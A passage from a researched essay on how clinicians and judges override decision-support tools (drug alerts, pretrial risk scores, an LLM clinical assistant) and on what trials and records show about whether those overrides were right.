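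The researchers also checked for harm by counting patients who returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The justification alert alone produced no clear increase. In practices that also had peer comparison, 1.4% of patients returned, compared with 0.4% in control practices. Some of those patients may have had infections that an antibiotic would have treated, while others may have come back because they still felt ill and wanted one. Because the trial compared seven combinations of interventions with the control group, one was more likely to stand out by chance. Still, the increase appeared where two interventions were pressing clinicians to prescribe less, which is where one would expect them to start withholding antibiotics from patients who need them.

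Asking for a reason worked in the antibiotic trial but not with the painkillers, and the most obvious difference is that colleagues could read the answer. A reason that nobody reads takes a doctor only a few seconds to give. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that 53% of responses were "no reason provided" even where a reason was mandatory. When a clinician in the antibiotic trial gave no reason, nearly the same words went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see them.

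The two trials also had different comparison groups. Strom's compared one alert with another, so it tested only the effect of demanding a response. The antibiotic trial compared an alert with no alert, so some of the 7 points may have come from reminding clinicians of the guideline just as they were about to prescribe. As a rough guide to how many, practices that got the list of alternatives improved by 5 points more than control, although that result could have been chance. The trial therefore didn't separate the effect of typing a reason from the effect of seeing a message.

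The antibiotic alert was probably also right more often. Persell and colleagues suppressed it for patients with other conditions that might justify an antibiotic, so it appeared mainly when the guideline was likely to apply. Agreeing with it was also easy, since most people with a cold recover without treatment, whereas a doctor who cancels a painkiller still has a patient in pain. The clinicians had volunteered, and the study paid about $1,200 for each full-time participant, so they may have been unusually willing to change.

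I think the audience and the accuracy of the alert matter most, but none of these trials separates their effects. A hospital can make reasons visible in a day, but it needs good data on each patient to suppress misplaced alerts.

The effect also depended on keeping the alert switched on. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) summarises a later research letter, which found that inappropriate prescribing rose after the interventions ended, so clinicians had not simply learned the guideline and kept following it.

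### A judge with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding how to release someone who had just been arrested. The judge could choose a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. Some people given cash bail pay it and avoid jail.

The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the person, including age and criminal history. It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The trial varied only whether the judge received this information, and the judge remained free to decide either way.

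Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen it.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
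| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The judge overrode the recommendations they saw in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, so the tool affected which people got cash bail more than how many.

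To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so the total number of wrong decisions is unknown in both groups. Randomisation still lets the researchers calculate the difference between the two totals.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and N of them would behave well if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, though nobody knows what it is. Without the tool, the judge gives 750 people signature bonds, and 150 of them misbehave while 600 don't. The 150 are errors of leniency, and the other N − 600 people who would have behaved well got cash bail unnecessarily, so the judge makes 150 + (N − 600) errors in all. With the tool, the judge again gives 750 people signature bonds, but 140 misbehave and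 610 don't, which makes 140 + (N − 610) errors. The tool has prevented 20 errors, whatever N is.

In the real data, the tool made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and those where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at knowing when to reject it.

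The trial could have missed a small benefit, though. Agreement rose by only 5.6 percentage points. If that many decisions changed and 60% of the changes were improvements, errors would fall by about 1 point, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The same judge also decided cases with and without the tool, and may have picked up its way of weighing a criminal record and applied it when the scores weren't there, which would have made the two groups more alike.

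### How the tool would have done alone

No group of defendants had their cases decided by the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance. In 159 cases, the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so the records don't show how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. The records do show how people behaved when the judge chose a signature bond after the tool recommended cash bail. The researchers calculated the limits of the range by assuming the best and then the worst about the missing outcomes, and narrowed it by comparing the two randomised groups.

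Even allowing for this uncertainty, the tool would have set cash bail for substantially more people who would have behaved well. It would also have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also worsened classification.

This result depends heavily on counting both kinds of error equally. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, and the judge set it in 25%. A new violent crime followed in about 5% of cases. If about 5% of those arrested would commit a violent crime on a signature bond, the tool would be wrong in at least 31% of cases, even if it recommended cash bail for every one of those people. The judge's error rate could be as low as 20%. Much of the tool's disadvantage may therefore come from how harsh its formula is. A county that considered a missed violent crime far worse than unnecessary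 bail might rank the two differently, and a county could also change the formula without changing the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a way to repeat the comparison with other weights.

They also propose a rule for when a judge should follow the tool. The rule keeps the judge's own decision by default and switches to the tool's only for kinds of cases where the tool would do better even under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. This cautiously puts the burden of proof on the tool, whose decision would never be used if it was probably better but this could not be proved. They mention other possible criteria, such as minimising the largest regret from choosing the wrong side.

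Other research on courts gives little reason to expect a large effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools. Between 64% and 73% of the time, a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave had a higher risk score than one who didn't, compared with the 50% that guessing would achieve. With tools like these, a judge who learns something useful in the courtroom could often be right to disagree.

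### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The alerts and scores in these trials follow fixed rules or formulas, but Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool built on a language model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, reported the study in 2025 in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which more capable models have since replaced.

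The tool, AI Consult, read the clinician's notes during the visit and responded with a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns. Clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow warning, but they had to view a red one before continuing. They could then ignore it, which made a red warning a "soft stop" in the terms used for hospital alerts.

The researchers randomly gave some clinicians access to the tool in a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits, and one treatment error for every 14. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't clearly differ between the groups.

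This is much better evidence than a count of accepted warnings, because the reviewers judged the final decisions. But it relies on written notes. A warning about a missing detail may lead a clinician to write a fuller note, which can make the same care look better.

The study also suggests that the override rule was only part of what mattered. At first, clinicians with the tool ended about as many visits on a red signal as clinicians without it, for whom the software calculated the signal but didn't show it. A gap appeared after Penda began coaching staff and tracking how they used the tool. Clinicians may have learned which warnings deserved attention, which would improve their judgement. Or they may have learned that managers were watching, which is a form of friction and could also discourage them from rejecting a bad warning.

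The comparison group had no tool, so the fall in errors is the combined effect of the advice and the freedom to ignore it. The overall figures can't show whether a stricter rule would have done better, because they don't separate visits where the model was right from visits where it was wrong.

### Randomising the difficulty of an override

None of these trials tested how the difficulty of overriding the system affects final errors, counted separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. The Pennsylvania trials varied that difficulty but measured compliance. The Wisconsin and Kenyan trials measured errors but varied only access to the system's advice.

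*Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, a trial protocol, describes an 18-month study that randomises prescribers between types of alert for newer blood thinners to compare the designs. Prescribers can also press a button to have a pharmacist review the particular patient's case. But an alert fires when a prescription departs from guidelines, so counting corrected prescriptions would measure compliance with the guidelines unless somebody also checked which departures were justified.

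To fill the gap with a trial, researchers would need to know what the doctor would have done without the AI. This is easy with drug alerts, because the original order shows it. With a diagnostic model, doctors would have to record their own answer before seeing the model's. The researchers could then randomise what doctors must do to keep their answer, such as click in one group and get a colleague's agreement in another. Independent reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from would decide whether the doctor or the AI had been right.

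The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, doctors keep their own answer in 80% of disputes if overriding is easy and in 60% if it is hard. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 80 disputes in each group in which the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in one dispute out of ten, each group would need about 800 disputes in total. The near-hard stop produced 194 alerts in six months among 985 clinicians. At that rate the trial would take about two years, and longer if doctors varied a lot in how readily they deferred to the AI.

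## What records of overrides show about who was right

Hospitals and courts keep records of far more disagreements than any controlled trial could produce. But a record shows only what the person decided, so researchers have to work out who was right. Hospital researchers have mostly asked other clinicians to review the decisions, while economists studying bail have estimated what would have happened if judges had followed the software.

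### Override rates by type of alert

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert. The table compares this hospital's figures with the ranges in the 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. A formulary alert suggests a drug from the hospital's preferred list.

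| Type of alert | Share overridden (2020 review) | Share of overrides judged appropriate (2020 review) | Share of overrides judged appropriate (Nanji and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–99% | 98% |
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% | 96.5% |
| Formulary | 61–85% | 57–83% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% | 2.2% |

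Clinicians often override both allergy and kidney alerts. At one hospital, nearly all the allergy overrides were correct, but almost none of the kidney overrides were.

The difference probably depends on who has the better information. An allergy alert may fire because a drug is related to one that once gave the patient a rash, and the doctor may know the patient has since taken it safely. A kidney alert fires when a blood test suggests the patient will clear a drug too slowly, and the doctor may not have looked at the test. Still, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was fluctuating around the cut-off.

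### How reviewers judge an override

In most of these studies, a pharmacist or doctor reads the patient's record and compares the override with criteria for that type of alert. A team of clinicians writes the criteria beforehand, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers usually agree. In the 2020 review, their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

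This shows that reviewers apply their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong, and results can differ widely between studies. Two of the reviewed studies covered intensive care units in overlapping months of 2016. Reviewers judged 82% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate in one study and 0% in the other. The second study used a different sample, overrides that clinicians had explained as "inaccurate warning", but a reader couldn't tell that from the percentages alone.

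Reviewers also generally judge the risk a doctor took, regardless of what happened to the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the primary-care study, reviewers faulted 34 of 158 inappropriate overrides for raising the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin, and 26 for possible damage to the heart. Judging by risk is fair to the doctor, since a reckless prescription can turn out well by luck. But it's weaker evidence of who was right than the patient's outcome, because the reviewers' criteria and the alert may come from the same guidelines. If a guideline exaggerates a danger, the software will warn too often and the reviewers will blame doctors for ignoring the warnings.

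Whether reviewers consider an override justified can also depend on what the doctor promised to do. In the primary-care study, doctors gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 44% of their overrides. Reviewers often accept this reason when monitoring would make the drug combination safe, but the 2020 review notes that nobody confirmed that doctors had monitored their patients.

Reviewers rarely check the alerts that doctors obeyed, which is where over-reliance would show up. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* is an exception. Physicians overrode 200 of the 382 alerts it covers, and only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. So even if physicians followed all 28, at least 154 of the 182 alerts they didn't override were irrelevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so alerts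 in general are probably relevant more often. Obeying an irrelevant alert may do no harm, but if it does, for example by depriving a patient of a useful drug, the error won't appear in a log of overrides.

### Whether bad overrides harm patients

One study in the 2020 review followed intensive care patients and counted adverse drug events, meaning harm from a medicine. There were 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 and 0.

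These results suggest that the reviewers' verdicts have some value. If inappropriate overrides caused all the extra events, preventing about seven such overrides would avoid one event. But the count includes potential events, where a drug could have hurt someone but may not have. Deciding that a drug could have hurt someone is close to deciding that the override was risky, so the verdicts and the event count partly overlap.

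Some of the difference could also be due to how sick the patients were. Patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately spent about 2.25 days longer in intensive care. An inappropriate override might have prolonged the stay, but a longer stay also leaves more time for something to go wrong, and a doctor treating a patient in crisis may have more reason to take risks.

Studies of other alerts also link inappropriate overrides to more adverse events, though the numbers are smaller. For alerts about high doses, the 2020 review gives 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), a study of these alerts, describes the data linking overrides to harm as limited. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*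 (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified only seven adverse events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

All these studies compare bad overrides with good ones. To decide whether to make overriding harder, a hospital would need to compare bad overrides with what would have happened if the doctors had obeyed the alerts. Obeying an alert might spare a patient with failing kidneys a toxic dose of an antibiotic but leave them with too little to cure the infection. According to CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, the intensive-care study's researchers recommended suppressing alerts that doctors rightly override. That helps regardless of who is right about the other alerts, because it removes disagreements in which the software was wrong.

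### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame bad overrides on alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts start dismissing the important ones too. If that's the cause, adding a step to every alert could make the problem worse by taking up more of doctors' limited attention.

The idea is plausible, but researchers hardly ever measure alert fatigue properly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition. Only one review gave a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Most reviews reported how many alerts appeared or how often clinicians overrode them, but only three reported how often those overrides were inappropriate.

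A high override rate can also result from useless alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing the rates for different types of alert. Tired doctors who dismiss everything should override all types at similar rates, and the most relevant type would then have the most inappropriate overrides. But in one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides without having the highest override rate. The doctors may have been reading the alerts and underestimating the danger. In that case, showing fewer alerts might not help, and stating more clearly how serious the interaction is would work better.

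In the kidney-alert study, forty prescribers received nearly half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while those who had received 20 or fewer overrode about 70% on average. The difference suggests fatigue, but it could also reflect expertise, because prescribers who see many kidney alerts may treat more kidney patients and know more about them. The heaviest overriders made appropriate decisions slightly less often, which is weak evidence against the expertise explanation.

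Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a large and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, relative to an established baseline. Hospitals would then have to measure how well doctors respond to a new alert before they tire of it, and keep measuring afterward.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

Court records are harder to use because they don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each detain 20 of 100 defendants but agree on only 10. The algorithm would release 10 people whom the judge jailed. Assuming that those 10 would have behaved like released defendants with similar scores is unfair to a judge who had a good reason to jail them.

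In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6. It recommended detaining defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total. The 62 judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

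The method has four steps:

1. **Match the release rate.** A judge who releases 90% of defendants may see more misconduct than one who releases 70%, simply because she puts more weight on keeping people out of jail. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, starting from the lowest scores. A judge who departs from the algorithm only because she is more lenient will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. Any difference must come from which people she releases.
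2. **Use the rota.** The court ran day and night, and judges took turns, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people. If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, her cases would show how that whole group behaves on release, and the figure would apply to every judge's cases.
3. **Extend the line.** Few judges release everybody. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.
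4. **Repeat at other cut-offs.** Doing the same for different risk scores gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

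Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The published abstract still gives the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The figures of 2.4 points and nearly 70% come from the 2023 working paper and are not in the published abstract.

The comparison with random choice is the least certain result. The estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. It also depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if everybody were released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, which is about 13 of every 100 defendants. If releasing the other 17 would raise that to only 14.7, they would have added about 1.5, a misconduct rate of roughly 9%. The judges would then have been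 jailing safer people than they released. That could be true, but a rate of up to about 20% among those detained is also within the margin of error, and at 20% the judges would have been doing a little better than chance.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. A more sophisticated machine-learning model beat 95% of them.

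### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Their experience, politics and legal training didn't set them apart either. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. Those facts mostly came from a written report, because judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat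 to the community, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on demographic facts such as race.

Weaker judges also reacted more when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop in releases did not detectably reduce misconduct.

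Better prediction may be only part of why the better judges had low misconduct rates. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges may also have reduced misconduct by helping the people they released. The algorithm offered no treatment in the comparison, so the method would count that help as skill at prediction.

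A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who is good, which would be a problem for any rule that made overrides easier or harder depending on a person's record. Even the "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

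### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge who releases a riskier defendant may have predicted the risk correctly and released him anyway, perhaps because the defendant has a child to look after. Counting the release as an error would mistake a difference in values for a lack of skill.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. They also analysed each kind of misconduct separately, since some judges might care mainly about violent crime and little about missed hearings, and the results were similar. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness. Within groups defined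 by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

These tests rule out a preference for particular groups better than they rule out mercy in individual cases. For example, the court's data may not record that a defendant has a sick mother, so the tests couldn't group defendants by that fact. The researchers accept that if judges have aims the law forbids, the results show that judges do their legal job worse than the algorithm but can't show that bad prediction is the reason.

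Judges do seem to consider other pressures. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they cite risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. The objection is also much stronger at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. Angelova and colleagues say this makes the effect of discretion hard to estimate there.

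An apparent override may not be a decision about the tool, because the person may have ignored it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the state's risk tool for sentencing. In the bail study, by contrast, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, so the judges were clearly paying some attention to it.

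### Judges who rarely follow release recommendations

A different approach is to compare judges who usually follow a tool with judges who don't. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, made this comparison. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed it released over three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet the share of defendants who offended again was no different. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

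RAND's rate covers the defendants assigned to each judge, including those in jail, so it avoids most of the selective-labels problem. The researchers conclude that judges who rarely follow the tool could release more people without affecting public safety. That seems reasonable, but the comparison can't distinguish trust in the tool from leniency, because a judge who ignored the tool and released nearly everyone would also count as following its release recommendations. The finding is therefore better evidence that strict judges detain too many people than that the tool picks the right ones.

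New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. They followed recommendations against such release much more often, including in 96% of violent felony cases.

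Judges departed from the tool more often for Black defendants. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release without conditions, judges granted it to 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. The tool made this recommendation at almost identical rates for all three groups. Controlling for other factors, such as criminal history and housing, shrank the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 points to 9. The tool already accounts for criminal history and housing, so judges who give them extra weight are counting them twice, which widens the gap. Goh and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't necessarily show overt racial bias.

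We can't tell from the city's figures how many of these departures were mistakes. An earlier validation study found that 92% of released defendants with violent felony charges and a release recommendation attended every court date. But judges had set bail for many similar defendants or ordered them held, and the figure leaves out anyone who stayed in jail. If judges were good at spotting people who would flee, the defendants who stayed in jail would have attended less often had they been released.

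Judges in New York may also have a stronger case that they were pursuing other aims. State law ties bail to the likelihood of returning to court and doesn't let judges set it for public safety. But it also requires them to consider factors such as past use of firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, and the tool omits some of the required factors. In violent felony cases involving weapons, judges followed only 11% of recommendations for release without conditions. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the tension in the law. They also can't tell how often judges looked at the tool's recommendation.

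### Which overrides friction would remove

These records cover overrides made under the existing rules, and the ones that a new requirement would deter could be much better or worse than average. For some types of alert, the overall rate is still enough to tell whether most of the deterred overrides would be appropriate. Suppose doctors make 1,000 overrides of each type, and the requirement deters 100 of each. At the rates that Nanji and colleagues found, only 22 of the 1,000 kidney alert overrides would be appropriate, so at least 78 of the deterred ones would be inappropriate. For duplicate drugs, only 20 of the 1,000 would be inappropriate, so at least 80 of the deterred ones would be appropriate. For drug interactions, 620 would be appropriate and 380 inappropriate, so the deterred overrides could be all appropriate or all inappropriate.

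When nearly all overrides of one type are wrong, or nearly all are right, records can therefore show in advance whether adding friction will help. But a hospital would need its own figures, because in other studies reviewers judged up to 88% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate. It would also have to trust its reviewers to judge which overrides were right.

The bail data don't allow such a calculation, because selective labels prevent anyone from marking each override as right or wrong. The 2.4-point increase in misconduct is the net effect of harsh and lenient overrides. Of every 100 defendants, the judges treated about 10 more harshly than the algorithm recommended and about 9 more leniently. If friction deterred a random tenth of all overrides, misconduct might fall by about a quarter of a point. But judges wouldn't give up overrides at random if they feared blame for one kind more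 than the other.

Elections provide a rough test of how public scrutiny affects overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The pressure led judges to make fewer lenient overrides, but misconduct changed little. There is therefore no sign that those overrides had been mistakes, although the change may have affected too few defendants for an improvement to show. A court that made judges defend every override in public might similarly jail more people without clearly reducing misconduct.

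## What happened when institutions changed the cost of overriding

Some institutions have changed their rules on overrides while continuing to keep records. Kentucky did this for bail, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for immigration detention, and several hospitals for drug alerts. Researchers can therefore compare decisions before and after the change. With records kept under a single rule, they couldn't tell which overrides a different rule would have deterred.

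### A new default for Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's jails and prisons had been filling for a decade when House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011. The state already scored the risk of people it arrested. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee interviewed the defendant, worked through a 12-question checklist and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. A pending case added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points.

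The law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk and set no default for those at high risk. A judge who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant now had to give a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words to the court employee on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Money bail can keep people in jail without a conviction. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The man couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

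The new default was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of those. Albright calculates that a default matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The legislature chose its cut-off to reduce jailing, and nobody had shown that the tool was right and the judges wrong about people who scored between the two cut-offs. An override could therefore reflect a disagreement with the legislature over values as well as a mistake about risk.

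### How much the recommendation changed

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. After the law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient in general that summer, both groups should have changed. Based on this comparison, the law increased lenient decisions by about 50%.

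The other comparison is between people on either side of the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points were barely less risky than those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. They had an advantage before the law too, because judges could hear "moderate" instead of "high" and because people with 14 points more often had a felony conviction. Albright therefore subtracted the gap that existed before the law.

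| Advantage in avoiding money bail (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the moderate–high cut-off | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Just below the low–moderate cut-off | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

Part of that may have another cause. Mentioning the risk level on the phone was optional before the law and compulsory afterwards, so some judges may have been responding to information they hadn't heard before. The second row of the table helps to measure this. Low- and moderate-risk defendants always had the same recommendation as each other, so the gap between them, which was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, depends on the label. If judges responded to the label equally strongly in both periods, they must have been using it in about 80% of cases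 before the law.

The remaining 20% can explain at most 1.6 points of the 6.2-point change, because the moderate label's full effect was at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8) and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation therefore raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%. This range allows for uncertainty about the label but not for chance, and the records before the law cover less than three months, so the true effect could easily lie outside it.

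A simpler check supports the main result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges probably already knew they were low risk. About 66% of them avoided money bail before the law, and the law raised that by about 15 percentage points. New information about risk is unlikely to explain the increase.

But Albright's method can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the duty to give a reason, because both began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. The recommendation also came from the legislature, and judges may take a statute more seriously than a suggestion on a screen. The 30% to 40% is therefore a combined effect, and we don't know how much of it would have remained if judges could have refused the recommendation without giving a reason. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many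 minor offences. This could have changed which defendants came before the judges, so Albright excluded those offences.

### How long the change lasted

Research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits.

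The law had less effect on how many people left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released, with or without paying bail, rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. Most of the people who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, so the law saved them money but didn't reduce their time in jail.

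If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate would have risen by 37 points instead of 4. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it for more than 70% of defendants, and others almost never did. Judges overrode it so often that having to say "flight risk" can't have been much of an obstacle, and saying it may have become a habit, as clicking "other" has for doctors. Kentucky also replaced its checklist in July 2013, so the later decline may partly reflect a different tool.

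The effect was even shorter in a large Texas county, where a risk-assessment policy began overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that the policy increased release without a financial bond by 6.5% and reduced detention by 8.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months. A trial or before-and-after study that stopped at eight weeks would have made the policy look successful.

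In a presentation of the research, Albright reports that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Goh and colleagues found a similar gap in New York. Neither finding proves that judges were biased, but a reviewer can hardly tell a proper override from a biased one when the stated reason is as short as "flight risk".

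### Who takes the blame

Albright attributes the law's effect to a change in who would take the blame. A judge's mistakes are visible only when someone they release goes on to misbehave, a problem known as selective labels. Judges therefore have a personal reason to be harsh, and a recommendation to release lets them deflect blame if things go wrong.

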